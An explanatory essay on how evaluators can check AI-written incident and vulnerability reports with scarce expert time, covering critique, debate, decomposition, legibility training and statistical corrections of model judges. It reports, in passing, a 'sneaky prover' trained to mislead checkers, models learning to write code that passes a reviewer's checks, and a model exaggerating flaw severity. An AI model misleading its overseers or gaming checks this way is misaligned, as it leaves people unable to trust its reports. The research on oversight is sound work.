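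Elastic's agent has a milder version of the problem. It uses the company's past acceptance rate for each category of report, and requires more evidence in categories where valid reports are rare. This is sensible for ordinary reports, but the first person who finds a new kind of flaw has to provide more evidence if the category has mostly produced false alarms.

The objection is weaker when the criteria are general questions. In Elastic's third stage, the judge asks what access a realistic attacker would already need and what they would gain. Asking this would probably have exposed Claude Mythos's exaggerated ratings of the Temporal and MinIO flaws, and an expert could write the question without foreseeing either flaw. But answering a general question takes more judgement than looking for an expected sentence, so the judge is less reliable than Lin found it to be with an official answer.

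Much of what looks like expert judgement may also be local knowledge that can be written down. Elastic says that its separate system for security alerts went from 60% to 92% correct verdicts, without a change of model, after it was given the company's investigation guides and the reasons why analysts had closed similar cases in the past 30 days. Nitu similarly argues, in *AI Scales Bug Bounty Reports. Product Knowledge Scales Triage*, that a general model can't reliably triage reports until people teach it about the product. Both accounts come from companies that sell security software, but they fit the earlier finding that specialists often can't judge a flaw's impact without knowing how a company uses the software.

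Past cases help less when an alert is the first of its kind. Elastic seems to accept some of this risk, since its *Maggie Musquez* author page lists an article on its decision to let AI close 12% of cases on its own. That may be reasonable for familiar alerts, where analysts have already explained many times why the event is harmless.

For test answers, an evaluator can reduce the risk by having the judge flag any important claim that no criterion covers, then sending the flagged answers to an expert. In the 02:14 example, the judge should flag the claim that the log entry was forged, even if it can't tell whether the claim is true. The expert can then investigate and correct the rubric, and the evaluator can have the model re-mark every answer at little cost. But the judge may also overlook a surprising claim or dismiss it as a mistake, so the expert's sample has to include some low-scoring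 answers that the judge didn't flag.

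## Can AI help a less expert judge check stronger work?

When a model judge flags a claim that no criterion covers, someone with enough knowledge has to decide whether the claim is correct. Evaluators would have far more people to choose from if generalists could do this with help from an AI model. A generalist here is someone who works with computers, such as a developer or system administrator, but doesn't specialise in forensics or vulnerability research. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the wider problem of how people can supervise AI systems whose work they couldn't check unaided.

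They have proposed four main methods, each with its own assumption:

| Method | What the judge receives | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Critique | A list of faults that a model claims to see in the answer | Checking a stated fault is easier than finding it |
| Debate | Arguments from two models for opposing answers | Refuting a lie is easier than lying convincingly |
| Decomposition | Several smaller questions in place of one hard one | The small answers settle the hard question, and no question is missing |
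| Legibility training | An answer from a model trained to write checkable work | A person can follow what a weaker model can follow |

### A model that points out faults

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how a critique can help a less expert judge. ChatGPT had written a function meant to open only files in a folder called "/safedir", but it checked only that the file's path began with those characters. A second model, CriticGPT, pointed out that files in other folders whose names began the same way would also pass. A developer who would not have noticed this can confirm it in a minute by testing the function on a file in a folder called "/safedir2".

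Researchers at OpenAI built CriticGPT from GPT-4. They paid contractors to add subtle bugs to code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. The contractors then rated critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained CriticGPT to write critiques that would earn high ratings.

For comparison, contractors with a median of five years' Python experience reviewed code themselves. They typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece and could run it. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. When contractors started from CriticGPT's comments, they wrote more complete reviews than they did alone. These reviews caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT's own and included fewer invented bugs. The contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own, so they seem to have helped mainly by filtering its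 comments.

CriticGPT still invented faults at a rate that McAleese and colleagues call quite high, and longer critiques listed more real bugs but also more false ones. Suppose 20 of 100 incident reports contain a serious error. A critic finds 16 of these errors but also invents a serious fault in 24 of the 80 sound reports. A judge who believes every critique rejects 40 reports, 24 of them sound, while a judge who can tell which critiques are right rejects only the 16 whose errors the critic found. The critic is much more useful to someone who can check its claims.

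The choice of bugs probably made CriticGPT look more capable than it is. In the main tests, people had either inserted the bugs or already noticed them, so the tests left out bugs that models make and people miss. Evaluators most need help with those bugs, and CriticGPT may miss them too, because it started from the same trained model as ChatGPT.

McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated flawless. When CriticGPT claimed a problem, contractors who read the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Second reviewers without critiques gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of answers rated flawless. This suggests critiques can expose errors the first reader missed, but the two groups of answers weren't the same, and some contractors may simply have believed the critique.

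In the 02:14 example, a critic might object that the report gives no time zone, and that the file server logs in UTC while the firewall uses local time. A generalist can check this by opening both settings pages. The critic might also claim that somebody deleted two log entries, because the entry numbers skip from 8,812 to 8,815. The generalist can see the gap, but an overloaded logging system also drops entries. Someone who knows how that system fails is needed to decide which explanation fits.

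### Two models argue before a judge

In a debate, a second model has a reason to attack the first one's argument. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about science-fiction stories. Two copies of a model read the story and argued for different answers over three rounds. The human judges couldn't read the story, but a tool marked every quotation that matched its text.

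The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, close to the 89% that people who could read the story had scored in an earlier study. They were right 78% of the time with a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, and 60% of the time with no help. In tests with model judges, more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive single advisers made it less accurate.

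A generalist checking an incident report can usually open the logs but doesn't know what the entries imply. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, came closer to this situation by including mathematics, coding and logic tasks in which the judge saw everything the debaters saw. On these tasks, debate gave little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. All the judges were models, so people might have done better.

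Kenton and colleagues also let models choose which answer to defend, as a model does when it writes a report. A model arguing alone convinced the judge equally often whether its choice was right or wrong. When a second model argued against it, the judge was slightly less likely to accept a right choice but much more likely to reject a wrong one. A model's defence of its own report is therefore weak evidence that the report is correct.

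These models are old, but experiments with newer ones have not settled the question. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in all. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of claims about little-known science and technology, and the researchers hid no source text from the judges. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

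The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but the final accuracy is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages suggest that about 92 people judged these debates, which gives a margin of error of about ten points either way. The debate group also started lower, so it could have gained almost nine points just by becoming unsure and guessing. Combining the judgements of small groups in a vote weighted by confidence brought accuracy to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate among themselves added nothing.

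Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could be due to chance.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve programming problems or logic puzzles and a second model criticise the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. Adding the critic raised the judge's macro F1 by 7 to 16 points in three of the five combinations of models, compared with giving the judge only the solver's defence. It made no difference in the other two.

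The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge also checked its claims. In the two failures, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less after receiving a critique. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but an evaluator can test both conditions in advance on cases with known answers. Removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so one good critique may be enough.

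Suppose one debater argues that an attacker copied the customer file at 02:14, and the other argues that the nightly backup did. The second debater quotes the schedule, which has a backup at 02:00. The first quotes the address the file was sent to, which isn't the backup server's. A generalist can look up that address in the company's list of machines and decide that this wasn't the usual backup.

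But if the debaters disagree about whether the intruder forged the log entry, both may quote real lines from the disk, and the generalist won't know which line matters. Some decisive facts can't be quoted at all, such as those in an hour of the log that the server has overwritten. Even when the records are available, a single adviser may obscure the relevant evidence. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that this caused many of the mistakes human judges made in an earlier study.

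The debate format can also exclude the right answer. If one debater must argue that an attacker was responsible and the other that a backup was, neither will argue that the evidence is inconclusive, so the judge needs to be able to choose that answer too.

### Splitting the claim into smaller questions

Decomposition began largely as a way of training models. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* summarises one such method, iterated amplification, in which developers combine answers to easier questions into a training signal for a hard one. A judge can also use decomposition to check a finished report.

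| Question about the 02:14 claim | Where the answer is | Who can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the server's log in UTC? | The server's settings | Generalist |
| Did the backup account read the customer file at 02:14? | The log | Generalist |
| Does the backup normally read this file at that time? | The schedule and earlier logs | Generalist |
| Did the file leave the server? | Network records | Generalist if both logs share a session number, otherwise a specialist |
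| Could the intruder have forged the entry? | The disk's file records and any protected copy of the log | Specialist |
| Is there anything else we should have asked? | Experience of similar break-ins | Specialist |

In this example, a generalist can settle about half of the questions, which could save a specialist a lot of looking things up. The questions left for the specialist are the hardest, so they may still take most of the time.

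Small errors also add up. A generalist who answers each of ten questions correctly 95% of the time will get all ten right only about 60% of the time, if the errors are independent (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Having two people answer each question that could change the conclusion reduces this risk.

The list of questions can also be incomplete, and the generalist may then approve a report that omits the administrator account created at 02:31. A model can draft the list, but the model that overlooked the account when it wrote the report may well overlook it again. A specialist could write a general list for a common type of break-in and let generalists reuse it. No published experiment seems to measure whether this helps people judge incident reports.

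### Training a model to be easier to check

The other three methods help a judge with an answer that already exists. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) instead changed the model that writes the answer. They did so because rewarding a model only for correct answers on school mathematics made its solutions long and eventually unintelligible. Contractors given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at marking them.

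The researchers then alternated between training two models. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger one, the prover, was rewarded for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. In each new round, the verifier trained on the misleading solutions from previous rounds, so the prover had to produce more convincing ones.

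The aim was for the verifier to accept the helpful prover's correct solutions (completeness) and reject every wrong solution that a similar model could write (soundness). Real models can't fully achieve either goal, but the verifier did become harder to fool.

By the end of training, human contractors could also check the helpful prover's solutions as easily as the original model's, and more of the solutions were correct. The helpful prover was still less accurate than the model trained only to be correct, a gap the researchers call a legibility tax. A security team might reject the clearer model if it found fewer vulnerabilities. One way around this is to let the model solve the problem by any method and then have it write a separate, checkable explanation.

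The training also produced a model, the sneaky prover, that was good at misleading people. Contractors judged its solutions less accurately over the rounds, though this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

The method needs many problems with known answers. In vulnerability research, execution checks could supply some of them. In forensics, developers would need to construct thousands of cases, and the model might learn to write clearly only about the kinds of incident they staged. School mathematics is also easier to check than an analysis of logs, because everything needed to check the solution is on the page.

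### People with AI help in security work

The best recent security experiment tested people doing reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does, usually without its source code. It did not test people judging that work. In *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026), 24 novices and 24 experts analysed two programs, one with a language model's help and one without. With help, the novices' comprehension rate rose by about 98% and matched the experts'. The experts gained little, and the model's invented claims sometimes harmed their work, especially when they were looking for vulnerabilities.

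The 98% figure in *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) is based on a participant's score divided by the time taken. A novice who gets the same score in half the time doubles their rate without becoming more accurate. An expert judge needs accuracy more than speed, so the result is weaker evidence for assisted judging than it looks. The model was most useful for recognising standard algorithms and did worse on new or large pieces of code, where specialists are also hardest to replace.

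In a smaller study, *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), 34 people looked for phishing emails and 24 looked for intrusions. With a model's help, the phishing group raised fewer false alarms and the intrusion group missed fewer attacks. But people relied on the model more when the task was complex, and its tone and apparent certainty affected how much they trusted it. People who most need the model's help may therefore be the least likely to question its answers.

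**Deference to an AI tool is hard to see in ordinary use.** Organisers of a 2026 software conference gave 28 reviewers an automatic pre-review of each submission. *AI-assisted pre-review of open-source software submissions* (2026) reports that, of the 17 reviewers who answered a survey, four relied on the tool's verdict on whether the software ran, and only two noticed any wrong or misleading output. The tool may have been accurate, or few reviewers may have checked it.

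OpenAI uses an AI reviewer on all of its internal code changes. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that more than 80% of developers' reactions to the reviewer were positive and that it did much better with access to the whole project than with only the changed lines. Positive reactions don't show how many bugs the reviewer missed. The same model also writes the code, so the reviewer may have the same blind spots as the writer. Trębacz warns that developers may rely on the reviewer too much and that models may learn to write code that passes its checks.

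A less expert judge may defer less to an assistant that cites its evidence, because the judge can look at the cited page. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people who reviewed debt cases with an assistant that pointed to the relevant passages were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than people without it, and usually faster. Reviewing legal files is like reviewing logs because both require finding a few relevant lines among many. However, courts publish their requirements, and people investigating an intrusion have no such list of what to look for.

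Security analysts already use models in roughly this way. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts made over ten months and found that the analysts mainly wanted help making sense of data and understanding its context. One analyst interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) had used a model to interpret logs from an unfamiliar wireless controller. A generalist could do the same with the file server's log in the 02:14 case, then check the explanation against the manufacturer's manual.

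*Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, by Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, studied whether models can write or help write the final incident summary after an investigation. The study involved 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. There seems to be no published experiment in which generalists judge finished forensic reconstructions with and without AI help. There seems to be none for vulnerability reports either, although the experiments on code review are close.

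### What a convincing test would need

The reports should come from current models and contain the models' own mistakes, because the mistakes people insert are different. The researchers also need to know the correct answers without relying on any judge. For forensics, they can stage incidents, including some where the correct answer is that nobody can tell what happened. For vulnerabilities, they can confirm real flaws with working proofs of concept, but they need a proof or a long expert investigation to show that a report is false.

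Two groups of generalists should judge the reports, one with the assistant and one without it, using the same evidence and given the same time. Senior practitioners should judge them too, with enough time to investigate. Without the senior practitioners' results for comparison, we couldn't tell whether an improvement from 60% to 70% meant that generalists had almost caught up with them or were still far behind.

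The researchers should also record the assistant's own verdicts. If it is right about 90 reports out of 100, a generalist who always agrees with it will score 90% while approving every one of its mistakes. The generalist can improve on the assistant's verdicts only in the ten reports it gets wrong, so the study needs many more than ten such cases, including errors of omission.

Such a study would be expensive but feasible. Each group would have to make about 290 independent judgements for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 70% and 80% accuracy. At 45 minutes per judgement, the senior practitioners would need about 218 hours in total. Both numbers would be higher in practice, because judgements by the same person or about the same report are not independent.

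## How should scarce expert hours be spent?

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 reports and enough specialist time to check 100. A random sample will show how good the reports are overall, but it will contain only about a tenth of the bad ones. An evaluator who needs to stop bad reports before a customer acts on them should check the reports where mistakes are likely or would do serious harm, but will learn less about overall quality.

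| How the evaluator uses experts | What their marks can estimate | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Random audit sample | The share of all reports that are correct | How common very rare mistakes are |
| More checks where errors are likely or costly | The same share, if every group gets some checks and the evaluator weights them | The quality of any group that gets no checks |
| A second expert on disputed cases only | The right mark for those cases | Mistakes on which the first two markers agreed |
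| Generalists first, specialists for what remains | The right mark for the cases generalists pass on | Mistakes that generalists made confidently |

### Why reviewing the severe findings isn't enough

Suppose a model produces 10,000 candidate findings and rates 1,000 of them severe. Specialists review 500 of the severe ones and confirm 450, or 90%. The 9,000 findings not rated severe could still be nearly all real or nearly all false. The same problem applies to the Claude findings that nobody outside Anthropic has reviewed.

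Medical researchers have the same problem. In *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity When Disease Confirmation Is Limited*, Walter notes that doctors usually confirm a diagnosis only in people who have tested positive. Unless people who tested negative are also examined, researchers can't know how many ill people the test missed. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) connect this problem, called verification bias, with selective checking of AI outputs.

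The evaluator can correct for the selection by also checking a random sample of the other findings. If specialists review 100 of those 9,000 and confirm 50, the overall share of real findings is about 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 50% = 54%. Pooling the 600 reviews without weighting them would give 83%.

The 54% has a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of about 4.5 percentage points, nearly all of it from the 100 reviews of less severe findings. Reviewing 600 findings drawn at random from all 10,000 would have reduced the standard error to 2 points. Reviewing the severe findings may still be the best use of expert hours, because those flaws most need fixing, but it does little to make the estimate more precise.

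Choi and colleagues simulated a similar choice with GPT-5.5's answers to multiple-choice questions, grouped by how confident the model said it was. When 200 checks were spread equally over the groups, the estimate of the model's accuracy was typically off by 4.56 points, compared with 2.46 when the checks were in proportion to each group's size. A plain random sample of 200 would be off by about 2.8, so grouping helped slightly, but checking the small groups too heavily made the estimate worse. The method works even if the model's stated confidence is badly wrong, because the evaluator uses it only to form the groups.

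### One hundred expert marks and a model judge

A model judge can mark all 1,000 reports cheaply, and the evaluator can use the expert marks to correct its errors. Suppose the judge passes 80% of the 1,000. An expert and the judge then both mark 100 further reports, drawn at random from the same source:

| | Expert passes | Expert fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Judge fails | 4 | 16 | 20 |
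| Total | 74 | 26 | 100 |

The older correction comes from medical screening. In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), Rogan and Gladen showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who are ill, and explained how to correct for the test's errors. Their method requires the judge's sensitivity, the share of correct reports it passes (70/74, or 94.6%), and its specificity, the share of incorrect reports it fails (16/26, or 61.5%).

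The judge's passes are a mixture of correct reports that it rightly passed and incorrect ones that it let through:

pass rate = correct share × sensitivity + (1 − correct share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the correct share gives the Rogan-Gladen formula:

correct share = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.80 + 0.615 − 1) / (0.946 + 0.615 − 1) ≈ 0.74

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take a different route that requires no assumptions about how the judge makes its mistakes. The evaluator starts with the judge's pass rate and adds the average difference between the expert's marks and the judge's. On the 100 reports, the expert passed four that the judge failed and failed ten that it passed, so the average difference is −6 points:

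correct share = 80% − 6% = 74%

Both corrections agree with the expert's own pass rate on the 100 reports, because the judge happened to pass 80% of both sets. The judge can therefore contribute only precision here. For prediction-powered inference, the standard error combines the uncertainty in the judge's pass rate with the uncertainty in the average difference. The marks differ on 14 reports in 100, so the variance of the difference is 0.14 − 0.06² = 0.1364:

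with the judge: √(0.80 × 0.20 / 1,000 + 0.1364 / 100) ≈ 3.9 points

expert marks alone: √(0.74 × 0.26 / 100) ≈ 4.4 points

Without the judge, the expert would have to mark about 126 reports to reach 3.9 points. At 45 minutes per report, that would take about 95 hours. The expert spent 75 hours, so using the judge saved about 20.

The evaluator can get a more precise estimate by giving the judge's marks less weight. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version with an adjustable weight on those marks, which stays unbiased for any weight fixed in advance, even if the judge is biased. In the example, the best weight is about 0.61. It lowers the standard error to about 3.6 points, the precision that about 153 expert marks would give without the judge, using only 100. Having the judge mark a million reports instead of 1,000 would raise the equivalent number only to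 about 161, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the small number of expert marks.

A judge that agrees with the expert more often can save many more expert hours. Suppose the judge again passes 80 of the 100 reports, the expert also passes 80, and they disagree on only four. The expert marks alone would have a standard error of √(0.80 × 0.20 / 100) = 4.0 points. With the judge, it would be √(0.80 × 0.20 / 1,000 + 0.04 / 100) ≈ 2.4 points, even without adjusting the weight. Reaching that precision with expert marks alone would take about 286 marks instead of 100, so the judge would save about 140 expert hours. The judge in the main example saves few expert hours, even though it agrees with the expert 86% of the time.

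The Rogan-Gladen estimate is less precise than an estimate from the 100 reports alone, without the judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for its variance, which yields a standard error of about 6.1 points in this example. The method uses the 100 reports only to estimate the judge's error rates and does not use the direct evidence that 74 of them were correct. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples generally.

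### Borrowing the judge's error rates

Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen anyway, because it can still work when the reports change. Suppose next month's reports are worse and the judge passes only 60% of them. If its sensitivity and specificity have not changed, Rogan-Gladen correctly gives 38%. Subtracting last month's six points gives 54%, which is much too high, because the judge wrongly passes more reports when more of them are bad.

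This advantage disappears if the judge's error rates change too, as they may when another model writes the reports. Suppose a second model is also correct 74% of the time but writes more persuasively, so the judge catches only 40% of its incorrect reports. The judge then passes 85.6% of the second model's reports. Applying the Rogan-Gladen correction with the error rates measured on the first model gives an estimate of 84% correct, so the second model appears ten points better even though the two are equally accurate. Without the correction, the gap would be under six points.

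*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this problem in real data. Two judges marked answers by two small models. The paper measured each judge's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. A comparison that borrowed error rates confidently ranked the two models in the wrong order.

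An evaluator who compares three models should therefore get expert marks for each. At 100 marks per model, this takes 225 hours, a tenth of the time estimated earlier for the full study, but the results are much less precise. With a standard error of 3.9 points for each model, two models' scores have to differ by about 11 points before the evaluator can be confident that one is better.

### How much can any judge save?

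*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if the judge agrees with the true marks no more often than the evaluated model is correct, no unbiased correction can more than double the value of the expert marks. This limit applies in the hardest situation for an evaluator, when a new model may be stronger than every available judge. In the paper's experiments with 2024 models, the value more than doubled mainly when a strong model judged a much weaker one.

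The limit assumes that judging a report is about as hard as writing it. A judge with the answer key to a staged incident has an easier task, so it may agree with an expert far more often than the evaluated model gets the answer right. Writing answer keys could therefore save expert hours by making the judge good enough to rely on.

A judge that often agrees with experts may not save them any time. When most reports are correct, even a judge that passes everything will often agree with the expert. In a less extreme case, Choi and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet an evaluator using it would have needed four times as many human marks as one using no judge.

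In tests of 56 combinations of judge and evaluated model on general-knowledge questions, the judge reduced the number of human marks needed in only six. It did not reduce the number for any combination on a second set of questions, which included images. These results are for a Rogan-Gladen correction, so they understate how useful judges can be in general. Prediction-powered inference with the best weight on the judge's marks is never less precise than the expert marks alone, although an evaluator with few expert marks may choose the weight badly.

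An LLM judge also has to work properly before experts spend time on it. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, screened five judges for a dental-hygiene training tool by looking for missing or constant scores, favouritism towards related models, and unusual disagreement with other judges. They found answers that had been cut off and cases where only one judge reported invented facts. Such checks can remove a faulty judge with little effort, but judges can agree with one another and still be wrong.

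### Disputed cases and generalists

Suppose the judge and the first expert agree on 86 of 100 reports, and a second expert re-marks only the other 14, siding with the judge on five. The judge's agreement with the final marks rises from 86% to 91%. It could not have fallen, because nobody rechecked the 86 reports on which the judge and the first expert agreed. If the second expert also rechecks 20 of those 86 at random and finds one shared mistake, about four of the 86 are probably wrong, though an estimate based on one mistake is very rough.

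When generalists mark reports first, the evaluator can treat their marks like the judge's and correct them with a random sample of specialist marks. But generalists, unlike the judge, have to be paid. If they were as accurate as the judge in the example, this approach would be cheaper than using specialists alone only if a generalist's mark cost less than about an eighth of a specialist's. If it cost a third as much, even the cheapest mix of the two would cost about 30% more than specialists alone. An evaluator who can't find enough specialists may still accept the extra cost.

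The case for generalists is stronger when every report needs a decision. Suppose generalists settle 800 of the 1,000 reports and send the 200 difficult ones to specialists. The specialists should also recheck some of the 800, because a generalist who overlooked a forged log entry won't have marked the report as difficult. If they recheck 50 at random and find three wrong, about 48 of the 800 are probably wrong, but the number could plausibly be from 10 to 130.

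### When the expert is wrong

These corrections adjust the judge's marks towards the expert's, and Lee and colleagues explicitly treat human marks as the truth. Suppose the expert in the example fails 10% of correct reports and passes 10% of incorrect ones. If that expert passes 74% of the reports, then 80% of the reports are actually correct (0.80 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.74), so the correction replaced the judge's accurate figure of 80% with a wrong one.

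More marks by the same expert will not remove this error. With 100 single marks, the six-point bias and the chance error together give a typical error of about 7.4 points. If two experts both checked the same 50 reports, and this removed every mistake, the typical error would be about 5.7 points. Two experts won't catch everything, but when one expert is wrong this often, checking fewer reports more carefully can be better. The experts should work without seeing the judge's marks or each other's, or the second may repeat the first one's mistake.

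To find out how often their experts are wrong, evaluators can slip in a few staged incidents or planted flaws whose answers they know.

### Several answers to the same task

The calculations so far assume that each report provides independent evidence. If the 100 reports are five attempts at each of 20 tasks, the same error may cause a model to fail all five attempts at a task. With a correlation of 0.5 between attempts at the same task, the 100 marks provide only as much information as 100 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 33, independent marks, and the standard error of the expert marks rises from 4.4 to 7.6 points. An evaluator with enough tasks should therefore have the expert mark one attempt at each of 100 different tasks.

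Analysts often estimate uncertainty with a bootstrap, redrawing the data at random many times and recalculating the result each time. Fiedler advises redrawing whatever units the study sampled, which here means whole tasks with all their attempts. The adjustment doesn't always change the conclusion. Rao and Callison-Burch still found eight clear differences between the classifier Jev and the language models when they redrew shared prompts and questions this way.

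### Rare but grave mistakes

A random sample is a poor way to find a mistake that occurs in 5 of 1,000 reports, such as telling a company that an intruder has gone when the intruder still has an administrator account. An expert who marks 100 randomly chosen reports has a 59% chance of seeing none of the five.

If an expert finds no grave mistake in 100 reports, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, the expert would need to mark about 3,000 reports without finding a grave mistake. That would take 2,250 hours, as long as the full three-model study.

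It is more practical to look where such a mistake would appear. The evaluator could pick out every report that advises closing the case and have a specialist check whether the intruder has lost access. If 50 such reports contain four of the five grave mistakes, the specialist can find those four in under 40 hours. The search doesn't show how many grave mistakes remain in the other reports, so the evaluator should present the result as the findings of a search, not as an error rate.

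### When the judge or the reports change

A correction also goes out of date. A company may update the judge model without telling its users, and the pass rate then changes even if the reports are no better. *Who Drifted* (2026) recommends keeping an anchor set, a fixed collection of human-marked items, and having the judge re-mark it regularly. If the judge passed 40 of 50 old incident reports in March and passes 46 of the same reports in June, the judge has changed.

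An anchor set can't reveal every problem. *PromptOps* (2026) notes that an unchanged judge can agree less with people when the cases change. If attackers start using a new technique, the judge may mark the old reports as before but misjudge all the new ones. Experts would have to mark new reports to reveal this.

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a system in which, every week, people mark about 300 explanations of why a service recommended something. The sample covers each of the LLM judge's possible decisions and gives extra weight to newer items. During a large trial, the judge's agreement with people never fell below the accepted range, but the reviewers kept finding kinds of mistake that the rubric didn't cover and the agreement scores would not have revealed.

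Few security teams could copy this, because 300 marks a week at 45 minutes each would occupy nearly six specialists full time. A more realistic plan is to have experts mark a smaller sample whenever the judge or the evaluated model changes, and to use the anchor set as well, which needs no more expert time once experts have marked it.

### Spending 150 hours

An evaluator with 150 expert hours for one model can get about 200 marks. A reasonable plan is to use 100 on a random sample from different tasks and 60 on reports where a mistake would do the most harm. The other 40 can be second opinions on the random sample, covering every case where the judge and the expert disagreed and a random selection of those where they agreed. The evaluator can then keep the random sample as the anchor set.

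The published result should include the four counts from the table comparing the judge's marks with the expert's, how the evaluator chose the reports, and which version of the judge marked them. Lee and colleagues note that evaluators typically report only the judge's raw pass rate, without an interval. With the four counts, a reader can calculate either correction and see how much the judge contributed.

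The plan should change if the first marks show that the judge agrees closely with the expert. In the example where judge and expert each pass 80% of reports and differ on 4%, expert marks on 50 random reports, combined with the judge's marks, give a standard error of 3.1 points, compared with 4.0 points from 100 expert marks alone. The evaluator could then use the other 50 expert marks to search for grave mistakes.
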